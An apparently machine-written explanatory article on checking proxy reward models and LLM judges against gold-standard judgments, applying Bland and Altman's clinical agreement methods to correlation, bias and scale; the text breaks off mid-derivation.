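# Measuring agreement between proxy reward models and gold-standard judgments

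## What is compared when a proxy reward is checked against a gold standard?

Developers of AI language models need far more responses judged than people can judge. So they use a proxy reward, a score that is easier to obtain, usually from another model, and that stands in for a judgment they would trust more. The more trusted judgment, called the gold standard, might be an expert's rating, a panel's average rating, the result of a test with a known answer, or sometimes a bigger model's score. Before relying on a proxy, a careful developer scores the same responses both ways and compares the two sets of scores.

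Checking a proxy reward against a gold standard compares two measurements of a response's quality, each of which can be wrong in its own way. Below, P is the proxy's score, G is the gold standard's score, and T is the response's true quality, which nobody observes.

### Reward models and judges

The classic proxy is a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name, gives the standard recipe. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model then has to find scores r that make those choices likely, under this rule:

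Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores to predict how often people will prefer A to B, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the scores are equal, A should win half the time. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%. The training penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people made. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred option scored one point higher and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the total penalty.

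The simplest way to use a reward model's score is best-of-n, where developers draw n responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the one that scored 0.7. Best-of-n doesn't change the model that wrote the responses.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model in training, known as the policy, generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats, often for thousands of batches. Because the reward is only a proxy, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

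The other common proxy is a language model acting as a judge, which requires no additional training. The developer prompts the model with instructions, the user's request and the response, and asks for a rating, say from 1 ("incorrect or unhelpful") to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). The appeal is mostly the low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent.

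*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes several well-known faults of LLM judges. The order of two responses can sway a judge's verdict, judges favour text they generated themselves, and their agreement with human raters varies with the task and the raters' expertise. The paper also cites an early result that strong judges still matched human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat.

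Researchers tend to study reward models and judges separately. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics, including judges, serve the same function because both score the quality of generated text. He found that less than 10% of the two fields' citations are to each other's papers. The distinction hardly matters for measuring agreement, so "proxy" here covers both reward models and judges.

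### What can go wrong with the gold standard

"Gold" suggests something beyond dispute. It isn't, and the way it fails depends on the kind.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that part of their pay depended on passing hidden tests. They got 60.8% of the tests right. The task was hard because checking one claim can take hours, and four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, which lowers the score of anyone inclined to trust the text. The 60.8% is therefore not a measure of expert accuracy in general. But accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the experts reviewed evidence from models that disputed the existing labels. The experts had the knowledge to judge most of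 the claims correctly, but one person labelling alone, once, did not reliably apply it.

Averaging ratings from a panel reduces the errors that raters make independently, but not the errors they share. If nine raters err independently, averaging their ratings cuts the typical error to a third of one rater's. But if all nine find confident prose convincing, their average rating will still favor it. Huang and colleagues note that agreement among annotators cannot reveal shared blind spots, so a panel's unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

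A checkable outcome, such as a maths answer compared with a key or a program run against tests, seems to escape human frailty altogether. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, collected the error rates:

- Rule-based checkers of maths answers almost never accept a wrong one, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions that drops to between 35% and 58%. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number and not the same string.
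- Program tests tend to fail in the opposite direction. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacker could find a patch that was known to be incorrect and still passed.
- The answer key can be wrong. Faulty references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject correct maths answers more often as the policy gets stronger. Outcome checks also assess only the final answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning gets full marks.

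Finally, the gold standard can be a larger reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. They therefore treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. This makes the experiment clean, because a gold score is easy to get for any response. However, "gold" then means whatever the large model outputs, and a proxy from the same family can agree with it because the two share a quirk. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually intend, and that it may not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate with one another.

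Mistakes in any kind of gold standard tend to persist beyond its original use. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced wrong preference labels that reappeared in later benchmarks, long after people had stopped questioning the source.

### The laboratory's version of the problem

The same problem arises in clinical laboratories. A hospital has an established assay for a substance in the blood, and its doctors have learned to act on the results. A manufacturer then offers a new assay that is faster or cheaper, and the laboratory must decide whether it can switch. Nobody knows the true concentration in any patient's sample, so the laboratory can only run both assays on the same samples and see how much the results differ.

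*Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement*, a University of York teaching text based on a 1986 *Lancet* paper by the statisticians Bland and Altman, distinguishes comparing two methods from calibration. Calibration checks whether an instrument measures known quantities correctly. In a comparison of methods, neither instrument is unequivocally correct, and the practical question is whether one can replace the other without changing what happens to patients. How large a difference is tolerable is a matter of judgment, which researchers should ideally make before collecting any data. In the text's example of two meters for peak breathing flow, a difference of 10 litres per minute would change no decision, while one of 100 would probably rule out the new meter.

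Swap "assay" for "reward model" and most of this carries over. (Not all of it. Nobody breeds blood samples to score high on the assay, whereas training does exactly that to responses.)

The laboratory view also pulls apart three questions that people who validate rewards often run together:

1. Do the two scores move together, along some straight line? Pearson's correlation coefficient answers this.
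2. Do they rank responses alike? Spearman's rank correlation answers this, and so does the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order.
3. Are they the same number? If so, every point on a plot of P against G lies on the line P = G. This is what agreement means.

Suppose three responses have gold scores of 2, 5 and 8. A proxy agrees with the gold standard only if it gives the same three scores. A proxy that gives 4, 5 and 6 ranks the responses correctly and correlates perfectly with the gold scores, but it is two points off on the first and third responses. A proxy that gives 1, 2 and 9 also ranks them correctly, but its relationship to the gold scores is no longer perfectly linear (Pearson's coefficient is 0.92).

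Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models rate 300 responses from 0 to 100 and compared their ratings with the mean rating from nine human raters.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with humans | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Spearman correlation with humans | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean of judge minus humans | +23.04 | +9.54 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.71 | 18.64 |
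| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |

These are weak judges grading the output of a tiny and very old model, so the numbers don't show what a good judge can do today, but the pattern is still instructive. The correlations alone would not reveal that LLaMA-3-8B overrates the average response by 23 points. The last row is most likely to mislead, because a judge looks dependable when its grades are almost perfectly repeatable.

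Even with better judges, it is still necessary to ask what is being compared. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which the correlation between judge and expert ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and it recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

### Four kinds of error

To say how two scores differ, and not just that they do, requires a model of where each one comes from. The usual starting point, which Buczinski (2023), in *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*, sets out for laboratory and clinical measurements, is that an observed value equals the true value plus an error that averages zero. Apply that to the gold standard, and let the proxy have its own intercept and slope:

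G = T + e_G

P = a + bT + e_P

By convention, the gold standard's line has no intercept or slope of its own, which amounts to assuming that G is right on average. If the human panel overrates long answers, a proxy that scores length fairly will appear biased against them.

**Fixed bias** is a constant amount by which the proxy scores too high or too low. When b is 1, the fixed bias equals a. Tiwari's +23 might be a fixed bias, but an average difference can't establish that, because the judge could score bad responses 40 points too high and good ones about right.

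**Proportional bias** is a discrepancy that grows or shrinks with quality, so b is not 1. A b below 1 compresses the proxy's scores relative to the gold standard, and a b above 1 stretches them. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports something that looks like stretching. A judge model and human raters scored the same material for bias, in the sense of prejudice. The two sets of scores rose together, but the human scores covered a narrower range, being higher than the judge's at the low end and slightly lower at the high end. However, random error in the judge's scores would produce part of this pattern even if b were 1.

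The same line, a + bT, describes a right-or-wrong verdict if T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the expected verdict, a is the false-positive rate and b is one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a = 0.336 and b = 0.502. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which gives a = 0 and b = 0.896.

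**Differential bias** depends on some feature of the response other than its quality, such as its length or which model wrote it. No single pair of a and b can describe it, because short and long responses follow different lines. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored work that study participants had produced with AI help, without knowing which model each participant had used. A judge model's scores were closer to the human consensus on work done with Claude models than on work done with GPT models. If a developer used that judge to compare the two families, the measured difference would partly reflect the judge's errors.

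**Random error** (e_G and e_P) is the scatter left over. It would change if the same response were scored again, or scored by another rater of the same kind. A reward model normally returns the same score every time, so rerunning it doesn't reveal any random error. But another model trained on a fresh sample of preferences will make errors on different responses, and the errors specific to each model belong in e_P.

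Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI-generated preferences are the reverse. In the notation here, that would mean a large e_G, a small e_P, and values of a and b that need to be checked.

### An invented example

It is useful to have one case in which the truth is known, which means inventing it. Imagine responses rated from 0 to 10. True quality T has a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. (About 1% of such values would fall off the ends of the scale. The example ignores the ends and treats the scale as unbounded.) The gold standard is unbiased but noisy, and the proxy is steadier but squeezed:

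G = T + e_G, where e_G has standard deviation 1

P = 2 + 0.6T + e_P, where e_P has standard deviation 0.6

All errors average zero and are independent of T and of each other. There is no differential bias.

The average gold score is 5. The average proxy score is 2 + 0.6 × 5, which is also 5. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that the proxy has no bias. Away from the middle, things look different:

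| True quality | Expected gold score | Expected proxy score | Proxy minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.4 | −1.6 |

With an intercept of 2 and a slope b of 0.6, the proxy score differs from T by 2 − 0.4T on average. The proxy therefore tends to overrate responses when T is below 5 and underrate them when T is above 5. The expected discrepancy equals the intercept only when T is 0.

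Three more quantities follow from the set-up. Variances of independent parts add, and multiplying a quantity by 0.6 multiplies its variance by 0.36. T has variance 2² = 4, so:

Var(G) = 4 + 1² = 5

Var(P) = 0.36 × 4 + 0.6² = 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8

Cov(G, P) = 0.6 × Var(T) = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

The standard deviations are about 2.24 for the gold standard and 1.34 for the proxy. The covariance comes entirely from T, because T is the only thing the two scores share.

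That last assumption is the most generous in the example. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models, pooled, give only about as much information as two independent votes, because they make the same mistakes. If a proxy and its gold standard shared mistakes like that, the covariance would rise above 2.4 and the proxy would seem more accurate than it is.

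## Why can scores that correlate strongly still disagree?

Correlation with human judgments is the most widely used test of an automatic metric, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020). Pearson's coefficient, r, is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the invented example it comes to:

r = 2.4 / (√5 × √1.8) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.80

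Many developers would be happy with that correlation. In *Judge's Verdict*, a benchmark of 54 judge models, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) follow a common convention and call a correlation of 0.80 or more "very strong". Yet this proxy overrates a response of quality 1 by 1.6 points on average, and underrates a response of quality 9 by the same amount.

Douglas Altman and Martin Bland recall in *Agreed Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2012) that, around 1978, they separately came across medical studies that used correlation to compare two ways of measuring the same thing. They published their objections in a statistics journal in 1983, but medical researchers kept using correlation. Bland and Altman tried again in the *Lancet* in 1986, with a worked example, and that paper became the most cited in the journal's history.

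### Shift and stretch

Bland and Altman (1986) point out in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* that correlation is perfect when the points lie on any rising straight line, not only on the line of equality, P = G.

Scores can correlate strongly and still disagree because a fixed or proportional bias doesn't change r, which depends only on how far each score is from the average of its set. Adding 3 points to every proxy score also raises their average by 3, so the deviations stay the same. Doubling every proxy score doubles both the covariance and the proxy's standard deviation, and the two changes cancel.

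Bland and Altman's example is a pair of skinfold calipers, which grip a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. Plotting the caliper reading against half that reading gives a straight line with r = 1, but the two measurements can't be mixed in one patient's notes because one is always twice the other.

*Strategies to enhance graphic and results interpretation of a regression-based approach* (Sotgia, Mangoni and colleagues, 2017) compares a hypothetical reference assay with four hypothetical candidates to replace it. Three of the ten samples are below, followed by the correlation and the average absolute gap over all ten.

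| | Reference | Candidate 1 (doubles) | Candidate 2 (adds 10) | Candidate 3 (doubles, adds 10) | Candidate 4 (scattered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sample | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Middle sample | 50 | 100 | 60 | 110 | 51 |
| High sample | 100 | 200 | 110 | 210 | 108 |
| Correlation with reference | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Average gap from reference | | 55 | 10 | 65 | 4.5 |

Candidate 4 is by far the closest of the four assays to the reference, but it is the only one whose correlation is below 1, so anyone choosing an assay by r would reject it.

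Real measurements can also correlate strongly and still disagree. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, discuss two ways of measuring bone density from the radiation that bone absorbs. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.98, but nearly all the points on their scatter plot lie on one side of the line of equality, which means one method almost always gave a higher reading than the other.

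A bias this regular is easy to remove once someone knows about it. Halving Candidate 1's readings would make them perfectly accurate. But r doesn't show that the correction is needed or how large it should be.

### The spread of the sample

The other main objection is that correlation depends on how much the measured items differ from one another. This is less obvious, but probably more serious for AI evaluation, because it applies even when shift and stretch don't matter.

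Bland and Altman (2003) used simulated data to show that correlation can fall when the range of true values narrows, even if the quality of the measurements stays the same. They drew 100 true values from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, then made two unbiased measurements of each by adding independent random errors. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.86 over the whole sample, but only 0.60 among true values of 10 or less and 0.62 among those above 10.

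In Bland and Altman's 1986 comparison of two peak-flow meters, the correlation between the meters was 0.94 for all subjects, but 0.88 for those who blew less than 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those who blew more. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well both below and above 500 than they do overall.

The invented example shows where the drop comes from. Write V for the variance of true quality and leave the errors, intercept and slope alone. Then:

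Cov(G, P) = 0.6V

Var(G) = V + 1

Var(P) = 0.36V + 0.36 = 0.36(V + 1)

r = 0.6V / (0.6(V + 1)) = V / (V + 1)

The 1 in the denominator is random error, which stays constant as V changes. When responses differ greatly in quality, error is a small part of the total variation and r is near 1. When they are all about equally good, error makes up most of the variation and r is low. The formula is this simple only because the proxy's random error, divided by its slope, equals the gold standard's random error.

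| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation | Typical gap between P and G (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.0 |

The proxy and its faults are the same throughout. A benchmark that mixes terrible responses with excellent ones will make this proxy look better than it is, as it would any proxy that can tell the two apart. The last column shows that the typical gap between the two scores grows as the correlation climbs from 0.50 to 0.94, because a wider sample contains more of the very good and very bad responses, where this proxy's compressed scale causes the largest errors.

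Bland and Altman found that correlation falls when the sample covers a narrower range. If we keep only the half of the responses with true quality below 5, the variance in true quality drops from 4 to about 1.45 and the correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.59.

Comparing correlations from different samples therefore requires knowing the spread of each sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies, and across 13 of them the correlation between judge and expert ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Some of that range must reflect differences in judge quality, but the invented proxy's correlation varies over most of the same range when only the spread of the sample changes.

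Correlation can be high even when a measurement is poor. In a study Altman worked on, two observers measured the circumference of people's legs. Their least reliable measurement, taken 15 cm above the kneecap, still correlated at 0.99 because people's legs vary so much in size.

A low r can also hide good agreement. A cardiologist showed Bland a paper that compared two ways of measuring how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The researchers had taken several pairs of readings from each of 20 patients. The two methods correlated significantly within only one patient, so the researchers concluded that the methods disagreed. Bland realised that if a patient's true value stays constant (V is 0 in the formula above), only the errors vary from reading to reading, and independent errors should have zero correlation. At the usual 5% significance level, we should expect one false positive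 among 20 patients, however well or badly the methods agree.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studied language-model judges that decide whether two records refer to the same thing. Three judges had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 on the pairs that really did match. The judges may be worse at scoring matching pairs, but these correlations can't establish that. The human annotators had scored every matching pair high, and the paper points out that so little spread lowers a rank correlation by itself. Similarly, in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and a group of human experts both gave scores near the maximum, which left little variation for a rank comparison.

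Researchers sometimes widen the spread of scores on purpose. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 samples of model behaviour, drawn equally from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. For guardedness, one of the traits, human and judge scores correlated at 0.78 on those samples, against 0.63 when the judges' scores came from all 2,500. According to the paper, this selection inflates its agreement statistics. It isn't the only difference between the two figures, since in the second case the humans and the judges had not scored the same set of samples. Choosing extreme cases is often good practice because it shows a developer how a proxy behaves over the whole scale, but it makes r a bad summary of the result.

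One or two extreme items can produce a strong correlation even when the scores disagree on the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) re-examined the practice of testing automatic machine translation metrics by correlating their scores for whole translation systems with human scores. If one system is far worse than the others, almost any metric will give it a low score, and that single point can raise Pearson's r regardless of how well the metric scores the other systems.

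### Significance tests and high values

Papers often print a p-value next to r. It measures how surprising the data would be if the two scores had no linear relationship. Bland and Altman argue that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated, so rejecting that possibility doesn't show whether one method can replace the other.

Even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. At the 5% level, a correlation of 0.20 is significant with 100 responses, and 0.07 is enough with 1,000.

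A recent example of this habit is *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), in which people scored 100 model outputs that a judge had also scored. For factuality, r was 0.884 with a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, and the paper takes p-values like this one as a sign that the judge is "highly consistent" with the human raters. But the p-value would have been the same if the judge had marked every answer one point lower. The judge may well be good. Its average factuality score was 3.21 and the humans' was 3.17, which is much better evidence that it is neither harsh nor lenient overall.

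Nor is there a value of r so high that the worry goes away. Bland and Altman's 1986 paper gives three cases:

- Two methods of estimating a newborn's gestational age correlated at 0.85. Babies that one method put at 35 weeks ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.
- The two peak-flow meters correlated at 0.94. One volunteer blew 178 litres per minute on the large meter and 259 on the small one.
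- Another team compared the same two kinds of meter and got 0.992. They then connected the meters in series, so that a single breath went through both, and r rose to 0.996, which they called a material improvement.

The team in the last case had a point, even though the correlation rose only slightly. The share of variance that a straight line leaves unexplained, 1 − r², fell by half, from 1.6% to 0.8%. If correlations above 0.99 can still improve this much, calling 0.80 "very strong" is not very informative unless we know what the scores are for.

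Bland and Altman suspected that researchers kept using correlation to measure agreement out of imitation. Textbooks show scatter plots with a correlation coefficient, researchers copy the textbooks and then earlier papers, and referees complain when the coefficient is missing.

### Rank correlation and R²

A natural response is to switch to another statistic, and two are close at hand. Neither helps.

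R², for a straight line fitted to the two scores, is r squared (0.64 in the invented example). It is the share of the variation in one score that the line predicts from the other. Since the fitted line may have any intercept and slope, biases that don't lower r don't lower R² either. Some software uses the name R² for a stricter quantity, based on squared distances from the line of equality instead of a fitted line. For Sotgia and colleagues' doubling assay, the ordinary R² is 1 and the strict one is about −3.7, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

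Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Like r, it is unaffected by shifting or stretching the scores, but it is also unaffected by curvature that preserves their order. A proxy that ranked every response correctly but scored all the decent ones between 9.0 and 9.1 would have a perfect Spearman correlation.

Spearman's coefficient also depends on the spread of true quality. In the invented example, it rises from 0.48 to 0.79 to 0.94 as the standard deviation of true quality goes from 1 to 2 to 4, almost the same as Pearson's. The share of pairs that the proxy and the gold standard put in the same order rises too, from 67% to 80% to 89%. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) reports the effect in real measures of audio quality. Within halves or quarters of the recordings, grouped by listeners' average rating, both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients differed substantially from their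 values on the full dataset.

### Judges that correlate and disagree

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of judge mattered when grading cause-and-effect diagrams that models had drawn from academic papers. They had several models grade the same diagrams. The comparison is between pairs of proxy judges and includes no gold standard.

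| Pair of judges | Outputs | Correlation | Mean difference | Standard deviation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 595 | 0.895 | −0.122 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 | 959 | 0.820 | +0.004 | 0.120 |

The table of judge comparisons doesn't name its score, but the differences make sense as F₁, the study's main measure, which runs from 0 to 1. If the score is F₁, changing the judge could move a model's score by 0.122, which is more than the gap between the best model in the study, which averaged 0.535, and the eighth-best, which averaged 0.432.

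The gap is also very consistent. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the same judge gave the higher score on about nine outputs in ten. The gap was similar for outputs from DeepSeek R1 (0.128) and from Llama 3.1 8B (0.114), a much weaker model, so it looks more like a fixed bias between the two judges than a proportional one. It is unclear which judge scores higher, because the table's caption implies Gemini and the accompanying text names DeepSeek.

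The pair with the higher correlation is also the pair that agrees less. Combining the mean difference with the scatter gives a typical gap of 0.15 for DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini, and 0.12 for the two DeepSeek judges. (The two pairs graded different numbers of outputs, so the comparison is rough.)

Correlation and absolute error also lead to different conclusions in Tiwari's study of two small local judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 95% confidence intervals for their correlations with human ratings mostly overlap, so correlation alone doesn't show which judge is better. Qwen's absolute error is lower, and the two judges' error intervals are far apart. Much of LLaMA's error comes from scoring too high. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would remove that bias without changing its correlation.

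The two measures even point in opposite directions within Qwen's results. Tiwari generated responses at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature of the responses | Qwen's correlation with humans | Qwen's mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.314 | 22.06 |
| Medium | 0.436 | 19.13 |
| High | 0.184 | 14.74 |

Qwen's scores were closest to the human scores on the high-temperature responses, where the correlation between them was lowest. A narrower spread of quality among those responses would produce this pattern, though with 100 responses in each group, some of it could be chance. Disagreement among the human raters probably doesn't explain the low correlations overall, since scores from pairs of the nine raters correlated at 0.967 on average.

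Han and colleagues' benchmark suggests that the problem shrinks with better judges but does not disappear. Of their 54 judges, 36 correlated with the human consensus at 0.80 or above. They then compared how often each judge gave the same score as individual annotators with how often the annotators matched one another, after allowing for chance. Nine of the 36 failed this test, though only three would have failed with a looser cut-off. A strong correlation was therefore decent evidence of agreement, but not a guarantee, on this task, which had a simple three-level scale and a reference answer.

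### When correlation is the right evidence

Correlation still has some use. Bland and Altman acknowledge in their 2003 paper that it gives some information about whether two methods measure the same underlying quantity. For repeated measurements by a single method, where there should be no consistent bias, they accept correlation as a measure of how much information a reading carries, provided that the sample represents the population of interest.

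Correlation ignores shifts and stretches in the scores, but this is easier to defend for proxy rewards because many uses need only the order of the scores. In best-of-n, a proxy equal to exactly 2 + 0.6G, where G is the gold-standard score, would pick the same response as the gold standard every time, so its compressed scale would do no harm. A reward model trained on preferences also has an arbitrary zero point, so it makes no sense to object that its scores are 3 points too high.

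The problem of spread is worse in best-of-n selection, which chooses among responses that one model wrote to one prompt. Those responses are usually much closer in quality than the responses in a benchmark. In the invented example, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 4 across the benchmark and 1 among the candidates for a single prompt. A developer would measure a correlation of 0.94 on the benchmark, then use the proxy where the correlation is 0.50. The proxy and the gold standard would order 89% of benchmark pairs the same way, but only 67% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt. Pooling prompts can also mislead, because a proxy can achieve a high correlation by giving higher scores to responses to easy prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

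The remedy is to compute the correlation on the comparisons the proxy will actually have to make. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) did this for metrics that score summaries, changing the calculation to reflect how researchers use the metrics to compare systems. It concluded that the improvements in metric scores that papers commonly report may not reliably predict which system people would prefer. (Even a well-matched correlation describes a fixed set of responses. Whether it predicts what happens when a model trains on the proxy is a separate question.)

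A use that needs only the order of the scores can also come to depend on their values without anybody noticing. Saklad and colleagues graded every model with the same judge, so a constant offset of 0.12 could not change their ranking. The ranking would have changed if they had graded half the models with DeepSeek and half with Gemini. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) plan for this problem in *M-GATE*, a continuously updated benchmark of language skills. Three judge models score the benchmark's translations, and their average score has a correlation of 0.78 with the average from three professional annotators. When providers eventually withdraw those judges, the team intends to re-score the stored translations with the new panel or, where that is impractical, to measure the offset between the old and new panels on a sample and correct for it. They will not mix scores from two panels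 in one result, however well the panels correlate.

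## Do a proxy and a gold standard share a scale, and when does it matter?

Two reward models may not share a unit the way two thermometers share degrees. If one scores typical responses between −3 and 2 and the other between 10 and 40, the difference between their scores is meaningless. So a developer has to know where the two scales come from before measuring fixed or proportional bias. Whether that bias does any harm depends on what the scores are used for.

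### What preferences reveal about the scale

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two responses' scores matters, which for prompt x is r(x, A) − r(x, B). Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to x leaves this gap unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the training loss stay the same. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward model could score all responses to one prompt 20 points above all responses to another, and comparing responses to the same prompt would not reveal it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

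Comparing only responses to the same prompt is a habit, though, not part of the theory. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that people could also compare responses to different prompts. With enough of those comparisons, only one arbitrary constant would remain for the whole model.

Stretching the scores changes the predicted preferences. Doubling every score turns a one-point gap into a two-point gap and raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, which the data can contradict. Bradley–Terry scores therefore have a unit, since each extra point multiplies the odds of being preferred by e (about 2.72). But this unit depends on how consistent the raters are. Suppose careful raters pick the better response 73% of the time when it is one point better in true quality, and careless raters pick it 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to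 the careful raters will put the two responses 1 point apart, and one fitted to the careless raters will put them 0.5 apart. The slopes of score against true quality differ by a factor of two, even though both groups value the same thing.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. If raters always choose the better response, a gap of 0.1 in reward and a gap of 5 produce identical data, so the data reveal only the order. If raters make more mistakes when responses are close, the error rate reveals the size of the gap. The proof assumes unlimited data and mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and real raters' mistakes may not follow it.

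### Ways to make a common scale

To plot their proxy reward models and gold reward model on the same chart, Gao and colleagues subtracted from each model its average score on the starting policy's responses, so that every model started at zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They still had to set a unit for the proxies' scores. The gold model had always labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, so the labels held no direct information about the size of the gap between the two scores. They therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring the proxy's preference probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set.

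*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recentres scores on each prompt's average over 8,192 responses and divides them by a fixed standard deviation of the gold scores.

Recentring sets the average difference between proxy and gold scores on the starting policy to zero, so that difference can no longer be measured. The two scores can still differ on the gain, which is how much better a response is than what the starting policy usually writes.

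Going further and dividing each score by its own standard deviation would completely hide the proxy's compression in the invented example. One extra point of true quality raises the gold score by 1 / 2.24 = 0.45 standard deviations, and the proxy by 0.6 / 1.34 = 0.45. These match only because random error makes up the same share of both scores' variance in this example. If the proxy's random error had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.6, one point of quality would raise its standardised score by only 0.35, though its slope would still be 0.6. Standardising can therefore make noise look like compression. It also brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because the average squared difference between two standardised scores is 2(1 − r), which depends only on their correlation.

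Preference probabilities can serve as a common scale on their own. A proxy agrees with people on this scale if, for example, people prefer response A in about 73% of the pairs where the proxy gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. This tests the differences between responses' scores but leaves the overall level of the scores undefined.

The remaining option is to have the judge and the humans rate responses on one rubric, say from 0 to 10, as in the invented example. Fixed and proportional bias then both have a plain meaning, because a 7 is supposed to mean the same thing whoever gives it. An agreement study should test whether the judge applies the rubric as people do. A reward model can use the same scale if developers train it to predict ratings instead of choices. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that this training sets the level of the scores because adding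 an unwarranted constant to one prompt's scores increases the penalty for predicting ratings badly. Training therefore pulls the prompt's average score towards its average human rating.

### Uses that need only the order or the gaps

Skalse and colleagues propose that data are good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits them gives the same result for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a bias is harmless if removing it would leave the developer's decision unchanged.

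Best-of-n doesn't need the proxy and the gold standard to share a scale. Any increasing transformation of the proxy's finished scores, even a curved one, leaves the same response on top. But if the proxy's scores rose less with quality while their random error stayed the same, best-of-n would choose worse responses, because the error would more often outweigh real differences in quality.

Reinforcement learning is more complicated. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution, in which π₀ is the starting policy, y is a response and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

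π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Substitute a proxy with intercept a and slope b, leaving out random error:

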